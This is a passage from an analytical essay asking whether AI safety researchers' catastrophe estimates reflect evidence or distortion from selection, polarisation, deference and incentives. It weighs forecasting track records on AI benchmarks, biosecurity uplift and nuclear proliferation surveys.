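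Even the updated forecasts soon looked likely to be too low. The panel predicted how long a software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, AI could complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the superforecasters' 3.5, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had tested an Anthropic model that managed tasks of 3.1 hours.

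The panel expects rapid progress, yet about 70% of the superforecasters and 58% of the experts think AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years will be positive. Most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would not have large effects on employment or economic output by now. A forecaster can therefore greatly underestimate how fast AI's abilities will improve and still be right about how much it will change daily life.

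### How worried forecasters have done

The closest thing to an accuracy score for safety-minded people comes from a survey that AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran around the start of 2025. According to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, half of the 421 participants expected machines that outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and three-quarters saw a greater than 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Most participants were fairly junior. Their views are common among AI safety researchers, though many participants presumably had other jobs.

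| Question about the end of 2025 | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; 1 is a human expert's level) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software faults) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
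| Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's top problem | 2% | 0.625% |

This is a good record for a year in which most people expected slower progress than occurred. Where these forecasters were badly wrong about AI itself, they also expected too little. They were reasonably calibrated. Participants could add ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and on average across the seven questions, about 77% of the ranges contained it. Only a minority of participants supplied usable ranges, however.

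They greatly overestimated public concern. The most worried participants in the 2022 tournament had likewise overestimated other people's forecasts of AI risk, and Bensinger had overestimated how worried his own colleagues were. People who fear AI seem to predict AI better than they predict how many others share their fear.

Survey respondents also forecast whether OpenAI would raise its official rating of the danger from its models. The median probabilities were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the models' ability to act autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. OpenAI raised all three. If the group's fears were inflated, it should have predicted more increases than occurred, but it predicted fewer. This is weak evidence about how well the group would predict actual harm, because a company's rating reflects its caution as well as its models' abilities,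 and a higher rating does not mean that anyone was harmed.

Epoch AI found that participants who expected human-level machines by 2030 scored about as well as those who expected them later. It doesn't report how scores varied with p(doom), although the organisers asked participants for that estimate too. That comparison would take little work, and it would test the immersion hypothesis more directly if the organisers also asked participants how long they had worked on catastrophe scenarios.

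Few people have been more immersed in a scenario than the AI Futures Project, the team behind "AI 2027". In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the team calculated that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction, but the best score for fixing software faults in mid-2025 was 74.5%, below the predicted 85%. Todd cites the team's later estimate that the overall pace was 70–90% of the scenario's.

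The scenario was therefore too fast, as one would expect if writing it had made rapid progress seem more likely. But the authors' median dates had been later than those in the story, which could also explain the error without any distortion. They also lengthened their timelines during 2025, so they were still responding to disappointing results after writing the story. And a forecast that runs about one and a half times too fast is much closer than one that puts a 2026 result in the 2050s.

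Paul Christiano's *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* allows a cleaner comparison because it gives numerical forecasts from two well-known safety researchers, Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Before the 2022 International Mathematical Olympiad, Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of being capable of gold at one of the next four contests, while Yudkowsky, who is much more pessimistic about AI's dangers, gave it at least 16%. Christiano proposed that Yudkowsky get one "bit" of credit if AI reached gold, since he had given it twice the probability (log₂ 2 = 1). If it didn't, Christiano would get only about an eighth of a bit, because 92% is not much higher than 84%.

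Yudkowsky won the bet, but Christiano had already accepted that observers needn't double their trust in Yudkowsky as a result, because neither man had thought hard about the question. Both men's forecasts were more accurate than the superforecasters' 2.3%, but the two men's worry about AI may have had little to do with this. One reader of the post guessed that most people working in deep learning, the technology behind current AI, would have given a probability above 16%.

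### Capabilities and harm in biology

Research on biological risk shows how a forecaster can underestimate what AI can do and overestimate what people will manage to do with it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, by accident or on purpose. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% when they assumed that AI could match a top team of virologists on a written test about troubleshooting laboratory experiments.

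Most participants thought this would not happen until after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of their forecasts. By their own answers, the experts should then have raised their estimates fivefold.

A later trial tested whether that kind of knowledge helps beginners at the bench. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted tasks involved in reconstructing a virus, either with the internet alone or with AI models as well. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict how many would complete all three main tasks:

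| | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% |
| Median forecast of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

This time the superforecasters were the most accurate and the virologists the least, with biosecurity experts in between. This is the best example so far of specialists exaggerating something connected with a danger. But the virologists' main mistake was greatly overestimating how easy beginners would find laboratory work, with or without AI. The virologists expected AI to raise the success rate by a third, while the superforecasters expected AI to double it. The groups were also small, and the differences between them were not statistically significant.

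The forecasters responded sensibly to the reassuring result. Of the 65 who answered again, 26 lowered their estimate of the risk of a large human-caused outbreak, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The 20% of forecasters who had predicted the trial most accurately had started somewhat lower, at 0.18%, but that group had only 15 people, so the difference means little.

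The starting figure of 0.3% is odd because, by the time of this survey, AI had already passed the virology test that was supposed to raise the risk to 1.5%, and the new question covered a slightly wider range of disasters. The two surveys had different participants, some of whom may not have known about the test. People asked to suppose a frightening result may also overstate how much it would change their minds, as Koehler's account of hypothetical thinking would predict. If so, p(doom) figures that depend on a long series of suppositions may have the same fault.

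### From short range to long range

People worried about AI have forecast its progress better than most sceptics expected, which removes one reason for dismissing them. Since 2022, the people most out of touch with what AI can do have been those who expected slow progress. Before then, a critic could reasonably have said the same of anyone who took superintelligence seriously. But a p(doom) also depends on whether very capable AI would turn against people and whether they could stop it, and benchmark forecasts provide almost no evidence about either.

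The panel's experts put the odds of an AI catastrophe by 2100 about five times as high under the rapid scenario as under the slow one. The Forecasting Research Institute found that optimists and pessimists both attributed the difference to society having less time to adapt when progress is fast.

In the 2022 tournament, the AI experts' odds of such a catastrophe were about six times the superforecasters'. A mistake about the speed of AI progress could in principle account for most of that gap, but not for the gap in the 2023 collaboration, where the concerned group's odds were about 200 times the sceptics'. The tournament superforecasters' estimates of extinction risk also seem to have risen little when they assumed that AGI would arrive by 2070.

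There is little evidence on whether people who are right about the next few years are also right about later decades. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) ran one of the few tests in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. They scored forecasts made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would acquire nuclear weapons and which borders would change over the next five, ten and 25 years. Specialists beat generalists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, even at short range. Forecasts about borders also lost accuracy faster as the time range grew.

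By analogy, the AI experts' advantage on short-range questions is a modest reason to trust them about AI's abilities in the 2040s, but a much weaker reason to trust them about extinction. Specialists in nuclear proliferation and border changes had many cases from before 1988 to learn from, while human extinction has no precedent. Tetlock and colleagues also admit that their samples were small, that their probability scale was flawed and that the forecasters had little time to think.

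The study's researchers had expected specialists to "cry wolf" to some extent, because people whose careers depend on a danger have a motive to exaggerate it. But for one check they chose an imaginary outcome, a nuclear war before 2022, that expert opinion had played down and non-specialists had taken seriously. When they rescored the forecasts as though that war had happened, the specialists' advantage vanished. In the 2022 tournament, by contrast, nuclear specialists were more worried than superforecasters, so specialising in a danger doesn't always push estimates in the same direction.

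Long-range estimates can also be too low because of bad arithmetic. If the risk of a nuclear war is 1% a year and each year is independent, the risk over a century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. People tend to underestimate how quickly risk adds up. A forecaster with an excellent record on one-year questions could make this mistake in a forecast for 2100 and never find out.

### What 2030 will settle

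The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. The Institute will then be able to check whether people who forecast accurately over five to eight years differ from everyone else in their views on extinction.

One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on superintelligence, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The experts put the probability at 9% and the superforecasters at 1%, so a yes would favour the experts by nine to one, while a no would favour the superforecasters by only about 1.09 to one. Other questions cover the share of people in work or looking for it, the software industry's share of the American economy, and the cost of green hydrogen, on which the experts could again prove too optimistic.

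The questions about disasters will be less informative. Both groups predicted about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030, so the result can't show which group was more accurate. Both thought an AI catastrophe by 2030 was very unlikely, so if none happens, the evidence will favour the superforecasters by only about a third of one per cent.

Questions about smaller harms, like the panel's question about an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people, would be a better test. Researchers could ask forecasters many questions about accidents and attacks on that scale, then compare the answers by how long each forecaster has spent on catastrophe scenarios. Within a few years, the results could show whether immersed people overpredict harm.

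## Recruitment, discussion and incentives among AI safety researchers

A forecasting record doesn't show how someone formed an opinion. Much of the evidence on that is anecdotal, and most of it concerns how people join AI safety, whom they argue with once they are there, and what they stand to gain or lose.

### Ways into the field

Many people meet the arguments about AI risk long before they have a career. A 2020 survey covered people doing or considering work to protect humanity's long-term future, a wider group than AI safety researchers. The median respondent first came across effective altruism or related ideas, such as Bostrom's writing on existential risk, at 20, and 27% had done so by 18. Respondents most often first heard of these ideas from a friend, partner or relative. In the conference talk *Will AI end everything?*, the speaker recalls that on their first day in America, in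 2008, the stranger looking after them thought they should drop what they were doing and work on AI risk.

The usual sources have changed since then. In 2014, 39% of respondents to effective altruism's regular survey had first heard of the movement through LessWrong, the forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays. By 2024 that share had fallen below 10%, while the share who had first heard of it through 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, had risen from under 5% to almost 16%. 80,000 Hours (2025) has narrowed its main focus to helping people work on a safe transition to AGI, so a student who asks how to do good with their career is now quite likely to hear about AI.

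Fellowships are the next step for many. MATS, one of the best known, had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 programme and made about 120 offers. For its experimental research track, it scored applicants on research skill, technical ability and soft skills. These criteria don't include fear of AI. But applicants also describe their motivation, and each mentor ranks their preferred applicants, so a worried mentor could favour worried applicants.

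*New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 professionals, with 15 years' experience on average, who called moving into AI safety the most complicated career change they had made. Such a difficult move puts off people who are only mildly concerned about AI risk.

Some eminent scientists have recently come to worry about AI by a different route. In the summer of 2026, immediately after receiving a Fields Medal, Jacob Tsimerman announced that he would give up mathematical research for AI safety. According to Gowers, Tsimerman was very worried about extinction and also saw little future for the kind of mathematics he enjoyed. In September, 42 mathematicians who are Fellows of the Royal Society wrote to its president to warn about existential risk from AI. *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk* (Green, 2026) says that mathematicians can see "independently,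 and very clearly" that the speed of AI development is worrying.

Most of these mathematicians have presumably never written a threat model, so years of imagining catastrophes can't account for their alarm. But they have all watched the same advances in the same subject, which makes their agreement closer to one observation than to 42 independent ones. Their first-hand evidence is also about the speed of progress, which doesn't settle whether very capable AI would kill anyone.

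### Convinced first, employed later

People usually read arguments about AI risk in their spare time and apply for safety jobs later, if at all. Those who find the arguments weak work on something else. Suppose 1,000 students read a book about AI risk, 50 are convinced, and ten of those 50 become safety researchers. All ten can truthfully say that they were unworried until the arguments changed their minds. Someone who heard only from those ten would overestimate how persuasive the book is, because it failed to convince 95% of its readers.

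This makes researchers' own accounts poor evidence for learning rather than selection. All ten changed their minds, but the field still selected them. It also makes it harder to compare estimates from before and after joining, because the change may have come years earlier. Someone in the second year of their first safety job could have been reading catastrophe scenarios for ten years.

The 950 other students aren't necessarily right, of course, since some may just have got bored.

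### Which arguments people look for

Selection may affect the arguments as well as the people. The forecaster Nuño Sempere argued this in an essay on why very high estimates, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070, made him uneasy. He says a small, clever community has spent years producing arguments that AI is dangerous, and no community has put the same effort into arguments that it isn't. Someone who hears the case and puts the risk at one in a million won't spend a career dissenting in a field they think pointless, so the best objections may never be written down.

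Members of Sempere's forecasting group compared this to Christian apologetics. Many more people work full time defending Christianity than attacking it, so the defenders have a prepared answer to every common objection, often one their opponents haven't heard. Defenders can sincerely feel that they win every argument. One member added that supporters of evolution once had similar resources against creationists, and they were right. The imbalance only makes winning arguments weaker evidence than it feels.

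A toy calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose there are ten good arguments on each side, and that each argument for high risk doubles the odds of catastrophe while each argument against it halves them. All 20 together would leave a reader's estimate unchanged. But if researchers have found nine of the arguments for high risk and only six of those against it, a reader who starts at 2% and accepts all 15 of these good arguments will end up at 14%.

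The most detailed reply came from an employee of MIRI, whose staff gave high estimates in Bensinger's survey. The employee argued that an imbalance of effort matters less as a debate gets older, because new arguments are rarely important once many have been found. In the toy example, once researchers have found all ten arguments on one side and nine on the other, the same reader ends up at only about 4%. The employee also thought that people could read both sides and judge for themselves, and had published a list of reasons to be less worried. Sempere's supporters thought one list did little to offset MIRI's much larger output on the dangers, and one pointed out that there was no "Machine Intelligence Skepticism Institute" paying people to prove MIRI wrong.

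Safety researchers do criticise their own case. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, for example, sets out the argument step by step and then goes through its weaknesses. But a person who mostly believes a conclusion may search for its flaws less stubbornly than an opponent would. Some paid work now comes from outside the field. In The Observation Deck's *Fool's Expertise* (2026), Cantrill praises a study by the research organisation RAND, whose team consulted 11 colleagues with expertise in biotechnology, nuclear weapons, climate change and risk analysis, and deliberately left out AI experts. That choice kept the field's opinions out, but it also meant that the team worked out the capabilities an AI would need to cause extinction, without forecasting whether any AI will have them.

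Caution about publishing filters arguments in the other direction. An explanation of how easy it is to build a lethal AI would be one of the strongest arguments for a high p(doom), and a responsible person who had one would not publish it. Outsiders can't know whether such arguments exist, so they can give them little weight, but an insider who has heard one might reasonably be more worried than the published literature justifies.

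### Discussion among like-minded people

When people who lean the same way discuss a question, they often end up further in that direction, which psychologists call group polarisation. In 2005 David Schkade, Cass Sunstein and Reid Hastie brought together about 60 people from mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs, both in Colorado. Small groups, each from a single city, discussed climate change, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Participants recorded their opinions privately before and after. The Boulder groups generally became more liberal and the Colorado Springs groups more conservative, and opinions within the groups became more alike.

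Such shifts probably have several causes. A group that leans one way comes up with more arguments for that side, so its members hear a lopsided sample. They may also want the others to think well of them. And people with a tentative opinion become more confident when they find that others share it.

AI safety meets some of these conditions. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) asked people in the field what mistakes the movement had made, and common answers included insularity, too little independent thought and too much reliance on theory. One critic of an invitation-only summit on existential risk in February 2026 complained that the organisers had partly chosen guests who already shared a set of ideas, recommended memos by leading members of that group, polled the guests, and then presented the results as the views of the field's leaders. An organiser accepted that the group was selected but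 doubted that the memos had much effect, since many guests had probably answered the survey before reading them.

The spread of estimates at the summit is harder to reconcile with polarisation. The middle half of the 59 respondents gave answers between 14% and 50%, and nine gave 70% or more. The Colorado groups became more uniform after a single session, but these respondents still disagreed widely after years of arguing with each other. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the safety researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance of everyone dying at about 50%, which many of his colleagues would call far too high.

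AI safety may be several groups instead of one. Critics of the summit listed MIRI, the campaigners for a pause, academic machine learning researchers and Anthropic's staff as separate clusters with their own outlooks. Polarisation within each cluster could then push their risk estimates apart, which would fit the large gap between MIRI and everyone else in Bensinger's survey. It could also lower some clusters' estimates, since engineers who agree that the danger is exaggerated are just as exposed to lopsided argument as people who agree that it's dire.

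The 2022 tournament nearly repeated the Colorado design, because experts first debated only with other experts. Strong polarisation should have raised their estimates, but few participants changed their minds. However, most of the experts had probably been discussing catastrophe for years, so any shift could have happened long before the tournament.

### Counting one opinion several times

Few researchers can check every part of an argument that runs from machine learning to virology, so most rely on each other. Deferring to someone who knows more is often sensible, but it causes errors when people forget where the opinions came from. Ten estimates of 20% are much better evidence if each researcher studied the question separately than if one studied it and the other nine adopted that person's estimate.

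Statisticians have a simple formula for the loss. If the errors in n estimates all have a correlation of ρ with one another, the average of the estimates is only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With 100 researchers and a correlation of 0.2, that comes to about five. With a correlation of 0.5, it comes to two. Asking another thousand people hardly helps, because the result can never exceed 1/ρ. Nobody has measured the correlation for p(doom), but researchers who have read the same few books and forums must share some of their errors.

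Researchers may also defer to an opinion their colleagues don't hold. In AE Studio's *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, most alignment researchers did not expect AGI within five years but wrongly believed the alignment community did. Those in the majority who adjusted their forecasts towards this supposed consensus would have moved away from what most of their colleagues believed.

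Deferring to specialists doesn't always raise estimates. One reader of Sempere's essay said they took the high figures of people who know a lot about AI, lowered them because of worries like Sempere's, and arrived at about 5%. Another suspected that 5% had come to mean "can't rule it out", and asked why so few people gave 0.1% or 0.001% when the uncertainty was so large. If several people reached 5% the first way, their estimates wouldn't be independent support for it, because each would be based on the same specialists' figures, lowered by an amount that was more or less a guess.

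### The contagion claim

Cantrill goes further. Five days after Coxon's resignation, he called Coxon "more vector than index case", meaning that Coxon had caught his fear from someone else and was passing it on. He argues that fear spreads faster than the evidence for it, and that eventually "the sheer number of frightened experts becomes its own kind of evidence". He illustrates this with a prank from his first year at university, when he and some friends told a packed computer lab that a virus was spreading through the machines. Students switched off their computers and lost work, and some refused to believe the pranksters when they confessed.

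Cantrill offers no evidence about how Coxon came to be worried. Coxon probably heard the arguments from somebody else, but that proves little, since most people also learned from somebody else that smoking causes cancer. The contagion claim can be tested if it means that people's risk estimates depend more on social contact than on evidence. In that case, people should become more worried when they join a worried group, even if they learn nothing new, and should stay worried after their original reasons no longer hold.

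Sempere reports something like the first pattern. He noticed that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the field lives, tend to raise their estimates. He also took part in a rationality camp for young people, and came to think that taking people away from their normal lives for long periods makes them receptive to new and strange ideas, whether right or wrong. A co-founder of the organisation that originally ran the camp wrote that its workshops for adults also had an undercurrent of getting people scared about AI risk "in a very particular way". The MIRI employee attended two of the workshops and found neither dishonest. An instructor says the camp separated from that organisation after 2019 and has tried to correct its faults.

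These accounts are memories and impressions, some from people who had fallen out with the groups they describe. The Bay Area pattern also has more ordinary explanations. People who are becoming more worried have a reason to move there, and once they arrive they meet engineers who know what the next models can do.

Brief exposure doesn't seem to spread the fear much, judging by Hoes and Gilardi's experiments with headlines and Field's with texts. Nobody has measured the effect of living among worried friends, which should be much stronger.

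Cantrill makes a stronger point about deference in his second essay. He argues that AI researchers' authority comes from their knowledge of AI, but a catastrophe would involve pathogens, weapons or power grids, which they may know little about. His example is Hinton, who misjudged what radiologists do when he said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them because AI would soon replace them. Cantrill wants to hear from specialists in pathogens, weapons and power grids. Some specialists have given their views, including the biosecurity experts who told the Forecasting Research Institute that more capable AI would make a major epidemic more likely, though on a scale far short of extinction.

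### What people stand to gain or lose

A safety researcher's salary often comes from donors who consider AI extremely dangerous. A researcher who concluded that the risk was one in ten thousand would be arguing for the end of their own project. High estimates also bring invitations and attention, and it is flattering to believe that your work might save the world. The same workshop co-founder thought this sense of importance had been part of the appeal.

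People who build AI, by contrast, have motives to believe that the risk is low. Many hold shares in their employer, enjoy the work and would find it painful to think that it endangers their children. A researcher who moves from a charity to a company may acquire all of these motives while keeping the same job title. The organisers of the mathematicians' letter tried to exclude such interests by barring anyone who had worked with the AI industry from signing. Green's post appeared on the blog of Terence Tao, who supported the letter but could not sign it because he had worked with the industry.

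Other critics think the companies profit from the fear. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball calls extinction by AI a story the industry imposed. The belief can't have begun that way, because Yudkowsky and Bostrom had made the case before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) finds the renewed alarm frustrating but acknowledges that the worry is old and motivated many of the companies' founders.

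Researchers also face pressure to sound moderate. One who privately believes the risk is 60% may say "more than 10%", which is true, alarming enough to make the point, and less likely to end the conversation. Hubinger's public figure took this form, though there is no evidence that he was understating his estimate. An academic who thinks the risk is one in a million may likewise say 1% to avoid looking arrogant.

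Audiences that expect exaggeration can encourage it. In the imaginary population with a median of 1.8%, suppose listeners assume that half of the variation in people's estimates is noise and discount every estimate accordingly. A speaker who believes the risk is 9.6% would have to say 38% to convince them of it. The reader who reported discounting specialists' estimates worried about creating this incentive, while another reader doubted that anyone was acting on it.

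Some motives favor high estimates and others favor low ones, so listing them can't show whether the average estimate is too high. It does suggest which statements deserve more attention. A high estimate from someone who will lose money by giving it is better evidence of sincerity than the same estimate from a fundraiser. So is a low estimate from someone whose charity depends on alarm.

### Changes of mind

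Belief in the danger doesn't always last, even when it has been held for years. *Why I no longer find rationalist AI safety arguments* is by someone who was convinced for about a decade that AI was humanity's greatest threat, a view they adopted "almost by default" after reading Bostrom's book. The physicist David Deutsch's work on knowledge and creativity then persuaded them that the standard case was mistaken. In The Deep Dish's *AI doom*, a writer who sympathized with safety researchers but wasn't one reports that their own p(doom) "dropped off a cliff" because of counterarguments they hadn't seen believers engage with, even as AI's abilities were growing explosively.

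The first of these stories would be hard to explain if immersion always made people more certain. But neither writer describes a career in safety research, and people who change their minds are much more likely to write about it than people who don't. Both found the decisive arguments outside the field, as Sempere would predict. Neither case shows that the new opinion is more accurate than the old one.

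The MIRI employee at first found it hard to take the idea of AI killing everyone seriously because it sounded "really weird". They felt able to weigh the arguments properly only after thinking about it for a long time, working through concrete scenarios and talking to colleagues. By their account, this rehearsal removed a bias. The experiments on imagination suggest that it could also have created one, and the employee would feel the same either way.

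Gowers is a rare case of someone who wrote down his starting point and then set out to form a view. Climate change had always worried him more than AI. In January 2025 he recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky that was never released. He thinks this was probably because he had raised only the objections that occur to everyone first. He joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's institute because he didn't know how worried he should be. By October 2026 he hoped to nudge readers towards taking the problem seriously, but described himself as "far too uncertain" to argue for any particular position on the risk.

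So a few months of reading left him more concerned but not confident. But the field had supplied most of his material. He had planned his essay around the paper by Critch and Tsimerman, then rewrote it as a response to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. A mathematician who had turned to AI safety gave him the book, and he finished it within 24 hours. He admits that he can't easily separate his own ideas from what he has read.

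A change in how people live may also change their opinions. Gowers long avoided reading Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* in case it made him a vegetarian. He later cut down on meat because of climate change, and then found himself caring more about animals. Changing his diet had made it easier to believe that animals matter. Similarly, an engineer who takes a safety job because it is interesting could then find it easier to believe in the danger, because the belief no longer threatens their way of life.

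No published study seems to have followed AI safety researchers' risk estimates over their careers, or even compared the estimates with years in the field while accounting for people who had left. The fellowships could do much of this cheaply. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* found that none of 17 programmes had published a comparison group or followed up the people it rejected, although each scores its applicants and keeps their contact details. Applicants just above and just below the cut-off should be very similar when they apply, including in how worried they are. If a programme asked both groups for their p(doom) at the start and again after three years, a growing gap would suggest that the fellowship and the work that followed it, rather than selection, had changed the estimates. The gap would be smaller if some rejected applicants entered the field another way, as is likely.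 To tell whether the change came from learning or distortion, the programme would also need forecasts on questions whose answers become known.

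## The record of other professions that study disasters

Toxicologists, epidemiologists and nuclear strategists studied disasters professionally long before anyone did so for AI, and many of their forecasts can now be checked against what happened. Toxicologists are usually less afraid of chemicals than lay people are, so immersion in a danger does not always make it look bigger.

### Experts who worry less than the public

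In the late 1970s Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein asked several groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, both put nuclear power first. Fifteen professional risk assessors put it 20th, but they ranked X-rays seventh, higher than the public did.

The professionals' rankings closely followed the number of people each activity kills in a year. The students and League members guessed that nuclear power killed fewer people in an ordinary year than anything else on the list, but they expected an enormous number of deaths in a disastrous year. So part of the disagreement was about whether "risk" means the usual harm or the worst harm, rather than about the death tolls. People who fear extinction from AI reason more like the students, since they can accept that AI kills few people in an ordinary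 year and still worry about a disastrous one.

Toxicologists have a more straightforward reason to be calm, because they know that a chemical's harm depends on the dose. Neil, Malmfors and Slovic, in *Intuitive Toxicology*, compared 170 members of the Society of Toxicology with 262 residents of Portland, Oregon. The residents tended to see chemicals as either safe or dangerous, and to think that even a small exposure to a carcinogen was almost certain to cause harm. About 30% of the residents did not agree that a one-in-ten-million lifetime risk of cancer was too small to worry about.

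Selection probably contributed too. Four in ten of the residents said they did everything they could to avoid chemicals, and such people are unlikely to apply for jobs in a toxicology laboratory. In AI safety, selection may have the opposite effect, by attracting people who are already worried.

Specialists sometimes worry more about a hazard than the public does. In *Risk Perceptions*, Ann Bostrom describes a 1987 US Environmental Protection Agency study in which experts ranked indoor radon, a natural radioactive gas, and workers' exposure to chemicals highest among 31 environmental problems. In polls from about the same time, the public worried much less about indoor air pollution and most about chemical waste and water pollution.

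Toxicologists are also an imperfect comparison for people who write threat models, because they handle many substances that prove harmless at ordinary doses, while threat modellers spend their days on disasters. A toxicologist may be more like an engineer who builds AI, sees it work safely nearly all the time, and finds talk of extinction strange.

### Employers and disciplines

The toxicologists also disagreed among themselves, and their answers varied with their type of employer. Those in industry considered chemicals less harmful than those in universities and government did. The industrial toxicologists had somewhat more confidence than the others in animal tests as a guide to human health, but tended to have less when a test had found evidence of cancer. The public, by contrast, trusted animal tests much more when the result was alarming.

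There can be good reasons to treat the two results differently. For example, animal tests often use very high doses, which might cause cancers that ordinary exposure would not. But if that argument persuades mainly people who work for companies that sell chemicals, their employment probably influences their judgment.

A similar experiment on AI researchers would be easy to run. The experimenters would describe the same safety test to everyone, tell half that the AI model had behaved badly and half that it had behaved well, and ask how much the test proves. If researchers with years of threat modelling experience trusted the test mainly when the result was alarming, and newcomers didn't, that would be a fairly direct sign of distortion.

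Slovic, Malmfors and colleagues repeated the survey in Canada for *Intuitive toxicology II* (1995) and found that toxicologists' technical judgments varied with their employer, gender and worldview. In *Trust, emotion, sex, politics, and science*, Slovic argues that values influence scientists' views of risk particularly when they work at the limits of their expertise, and no one has tested expertise in extinction caused by AI.

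The pattern also appears in judgements of nuclear risks. Barke and Jenkins-Smith (1993), in *Politics and scientific expertise*, surveyed 1,011 scientists and engineers about nuclear energy and waste. Life scientists saw greater risks than physicists, chemists and engineers did. Whatever their field, scientists in universities and in state or local government saw greater risks than those who worked as business consultants, for federal organisations or in private laboratories.

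A physicist probably knows more about how a reactor could fail, and a biologist probably knows more about what radiation does to the body, so it isn't obvious which of them is better informed about the overall danger. The link between people's employers and their views of the risk is just as hard to interpret, because people may choose employers who share their views, or their work may influence those views. Either way, the large gap between MIRI staff and people at other employers in Bensinger's survey of AI researchers looks normal for a disputed risk.

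### The Lugar survey

None of these comparisons shows who was right. For that we need forecasts with a deadline.

In late 2004 and early 2005, the US senator Richard Lugar sent a questionnaire to 132 specialists in national security and weapons proliferation, and 85 completed it. *The Lugar Survey on Proliferation Threats and Responses* (Lugar, 2005) reports that 79 of them estimated the chance of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years, and their average was 29.2%. The median was 20%, and four answers of 100% had pulled the average up. No such attack happened in the next twenty years.

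Those four people were wrong, but a decade without an attack is weak evidence about the other forecasts. Suppose one forecaster had put the chance of an attack at 29% and another at 3%. Their chances of no attack would be 71% and 97%, so the outcome favours the lower estimate by 0.97/0.71, or about 1.4 to 1. If the risk stayed the same, it would take more than nine such decades for that ratio to reach 20 to 1. Having 79 respondents doesn't strengthen the evidence, because they were all forecasting the same event.

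The survey's median five-year estimates were 10% for a nuclear attack and 25% for a dirty bomb, which spreads radioactive material with ordinary explosives. People who give such figures expect five years without either. A writer at Arms Control Wonk (2009), a blog for specialists, overlooked this when he or she remarked, after four years without a disaster, that 2010 would have to be very gruesome for the estimates to be valid.

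Lugar's survey also asked how many countries would acquire nuclear weapons. The median answers were two within five years, four within ten and six within twenty, but only North Korea acquired them in those twenty years. Of the 63 people who answered the twenty-year question, just three had predicted fewer than two. Nearly everyone erred in the same direction, which is much better evidence of a bias than one attack that didn't happen.

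Selection, advocacy and availability could all have raised the estimates. Lugar, who had co-written the law that created an American programme to secure and destroy Soviet weapons, sent the questionnaire to people whose opinions he valued. Nearly four-fifths of respondents thought their country spent too little on stopping proliferation, and none thought it spent too much. The attacks of 11 September 2001 were recent, and so was the discovery that the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had been selling nuclear technology to other countries.

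High annual estimates can be tested against events sooner than low ones. In 2007 the physicist Richard Garwin, who helped design the first hydrogen bomb, told Congress that there was perhaps a 20% chance of a nuclear explosion in the next year, though it could be 10%. Arms Control Wonk (2007) carried an objection from another specialist in nuclear terrorism, who thought the risk was about a tenth of that. He pointed out that 20% a year compounds to nearly 90% over ten years. At a constant 20% a year, the chance of getting through the following 19 years without an explosion would have been about 1.4%. But Garwin was forecasting only one year and may have expected the risk to change.

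### Nuclear specialists who did better

The specialists whom Tetlock and colleagues questioned in 1988 and 1997 overestimated how far nuclear weapons would spread, but by less than the non-specialists did. Among forecasts that gave a country more than a 50% chance of becoming a declared nuclear power, 23% of the specialists' were wrong, compared with 45% of the non-specialists'. In 1997 the specialists put the chance that someone would use nuclear weapons in combat within ten years at 5% on average, while the non-specialists put it at 13%.

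Less than eight years later, Lugar's respondents put the probability of a similar event at 29%. The surveys covered different people and slightly different events, and the 1997 survey included only eleven nuclear specialists. Still, the gap between the two groups of specialists seems larger than the gap between specialists and non-specialists in 1997. A survey's date and organiser may affect the estimates more than whether the respondents are specialists.

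The best recent comparison is *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (Williams, Karger and colleagues, 2024), which reports estimates of the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people within a five-year period before 2045. The median was 5% among 110 nuclear experts, 1% among 41 superforecasters and 10% among 401 members of the public. The ratio between the experts' and superforecasters' medians is close to the one for AI catastrophe in the 2022 tournament.

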